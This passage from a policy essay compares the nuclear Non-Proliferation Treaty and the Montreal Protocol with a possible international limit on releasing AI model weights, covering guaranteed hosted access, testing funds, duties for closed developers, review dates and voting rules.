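The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, allowed the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises all members' right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

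Many states call the treaty discriminatory because no country can move into the privileged group, whatever it does. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. It refuses, and the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2025) has called for a disarmament framework that is "non-discriminatory". India still follows many of the treaty's norms voluntarily, as VCDNP's *Memo from New York* notes.

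States without nuclear weapons also complain that the five have not kept their promise. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, target or penalty. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave these states some leverage, but in 1995 the parties agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely. The nuclear powers did cut their arsenals for decades, but the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), a group of states without nuclear weapons that includes Japan, says progress has stalled and a new arms race has begun.

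In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, despite their own quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included a moratorium on producing material for bombs and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks.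 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the five it was wrong to assume that other states would keep their commitments regardless.

The other states still get something in return for their restraint. The treaty has 191 members, and each is safer because its neighbours have no nuclear weapons. An unfair treaty may be better for them than none, which also helps explain why the nuclear powers can neglect their promise.

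A rule that only restricted publication would divide AI developers in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their strongest models and sell access to them, while others could not have copies. The division would be less rigid than the nuclear one because any company may host models, but a Chinese company with few chips would find that difficult.

### Guaranteed access and funded testing

A country that loses open weights needs a substitute, as the driver with epilepsy needs a taxi, and the closest one is hosted access. Hosted access is a poor substitute if one government can cut it off, as the United States did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. To prevent that, companies in several countries could each hold a copy of the weights and promise to serve one another's customers.

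Suppose each of three host countries has a 10 per cent chance of suspending access during some period, and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each site. If these events are independent, the chance that all three countries suspend access is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single host. But the chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one site rises from 2 to 5.9 per cent. Allied governments might also suspend access together. Two well-guarded hosts in countries that are not close allies could therefore be better than five in one alliance.

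The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and members can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett paid for the reserve. An international body could host a model for its members in the same way, although a stolen copy of the model would do far more damage than the loss of a drum of reactor fuel.

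The American government would have to give up the power it used in June, and developers would have to give up control of copies of their most valuable product. No government appears to have offered this. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states that join their proposed treaty access to AI infrastructure, or possibly using economic sanctions instead. But the United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council, so a country that relied on this access would depend on those two governments.

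Rich states and the largest developers could pay for testing. If 50 models a year needed a full assessment at the $2 million assumed earlier, testing would cost $100 million a year, less than half of what the Montreal fund will have per year from 2027 to 2029. The World Internet Conference notes that the UN Secretary-General has published voluntary financing options for building countries' AI capacity. Voluntary contributions are a weaker basis for funding than the fixed shares that countries pay into the Montreal fund.

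The Montreal rule for funding shortfalls would not work for weights, because untested models published while the testing fund was short would stay public after the money arrived. Governments could instead delay new hosted models from companies in the states that had not paid. This would put pressure on those states, and the delay could end as soon as they paid.

### Free use below the limit

Countries that accept a limit would also want a guarantee that nobody will restrict models below it, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy. The United States would have to give up broad bans on harmless Chinese models, and China would have to drop its plan to require export licences for them. The tests proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai would both set lighter requirements for less capable models, but neither binds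 a government.

Other rules can weaken a guarantee of access, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would preserve access to existing models and leave small training runs unmonitored, but it would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A ministry could therefore run GLM-5.2 privately but would probably have to run the much larger Kimi K3 in a monitored facility.

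The equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, which is why Iran's nuclear programme causes so much conflict. Guaranteed access to AI models would cause similar disputes, because a developer can take a permitted model and train it past the limit, as Z.ai might have done if the limit had fallen between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The guarantee should therefore cover using and modifying a permitted model, but if the changes make it much more capable, the developer should have to test the modified version before publishing it.

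### Duties for closed developers

Developers of hosted models should have duties too, or the countries that give up open weights could get little in return. If thieves stole a closed model, criminals would have the abilities that the limit on open weights was meant to keep from them, and countries such as Chile would have given up open models for nothing. The most relevant duties are security against theft and independent testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to pay for better security, show outsiders some of their secrets and accept that a failed test could delay a launch.

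Companies have offered part of this. The tests Amodei proposes would cover closed models too, and Anthropic has promised to let the American government test its future frontier models. But a Chilean minister has little reason to trust American officials' tests of an American company's product, especially if those officials also want the company to succeed. Testers from several countries would be more convincing.

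The failure of Article VI suggests that these duties need a deadline, a measurable standard and a penalty. If a host failed its security audit, allowing other countries to publish dangerous weights would be a bad penalty, because publication is permanent and would hurt everyone. A better penalty would be to bar the host from selling access to its newest model until it passed.

These duties would leave the best models with the companies that have them now. A cap on new training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, comes closer to disarmament because closed developers would also have to stop building larger models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

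### Review dates

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels must help the parties reassess the limits at least every four years. That is too slow for AI. If open-weight developers reached a fixed limit six months after it took effect, they would wait another three and a half years for a review, even if better defences had since made the limit needlessly strict. A yearly review would suit the pace of AI better. Scher and colleagues would let states change their training thresholds after the treaty takes effect.

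A review needs a rule for when states cannot agree. If the limit continues, companies that offer hosted models profit from every failed review, and their governments have little reason to compromise, as with the nuclear powers after 1995. If the limit expires, developers may publish models that nobody can recall. The limit could instead continue while the states that benefit from it pay more each year into the fund for testing and access. Those states would lose the advantage of waiting, which none of the proposals by Scher and colleagues, Amodei, or Concordia AI and Z.ai would require them to give up.

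### A say in setting the limit

The Montreal Protocol also gives the countries it burdens a vote. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rich ones. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it.

Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 rich ones vote, so that a proposal needs 100 votes. The developing countries have enough votes to reach 100, but they still need a majority of the rich countries, which is 21. If all 40 rich countries agree, they need 60 developing ones. In practice the parties have preferred to bargain rather than vote. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an official warned at a preparatory meeting in 2026 that a disputed committee seat might force the first vote in the treaty's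 history.

For a rule on weights, the two groups could be states with developers near the limit and states that mainly use other countries' models. The United States and China would have to share control with countries that have no frontier developers. Scher and colleagues instead propose an executive council that starts with only those two members, because a small group can change the rules quickly. The World Internet Conference prefers a framework centred on the United Nations, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Neither idea settles who would vote on a release limit.

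A decision to block a dangerous model is useless if it comes a week after the developer publishes it. A small council could therefore have the power to block a release for 90 days, after which the block would end unless both groups of states confirmed it. Raising the limit should always require a majority in each group of states, because nobody can reverse the releases that follow.

Nozick thinks people may forbid a dangerous activity without the prior agreement of those who want to do it, as long as they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. A good practical reason for this view is that if every state had to agree to a rule, the last one could demand almost all of the rule's benefit in return for signing.

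Developers also publish weights without everyone's consent. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without asking hospitals in Chile or France, although criminals could use the model against them. Requiring unanimous consent before any restriction would protect the publisher's freedom to impose a risk but would ignore the people exposed to it.

Still, compensation is not enough when the people who benefit from a rule also decide how strict it is and how much the losers deserve. Testing a model's abilities does not settle how much risk is worth accepting in exchange for a free model that works in a local language. A government with few cybersecurity specialists and no other source of AI may judge this differently from the United States. If that government has no part in the decision, others can easily overlook its losses, even when they act in good faith.

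International trade law can require a country to negotiate seriously with others before it restricts their trade, without requiring their agreement. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body considered an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing methods killed sea turtles. It found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. In 2001 it accepted a revised version because the United States had since made serious efforts to reach an agreement with the countries it had neglected, and it did not require those efforts to succeed. By this standard, a limit on releasing weights could be fair without every country's agreement, but not if a few governments set it without trying to negotiate with the rest.

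Agreement under pressure is also weaker evidence of fairness. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions, and countries that refused the draft treaty on superintelligence could face sanctions. Some pressure may be necessary because a single country outside the rule can undermine it, but a country that signs under pressure may not think the terms are fair.

Some countries will have a say because of their bargaining power, even if the rules don't give them one. A limit on releases would achieve little without China, so other governments would have to offer China terms it could accept. Uganda and Chile can't stop such a limit by refusing to join, so a formal vote would matter far more to them than to China.
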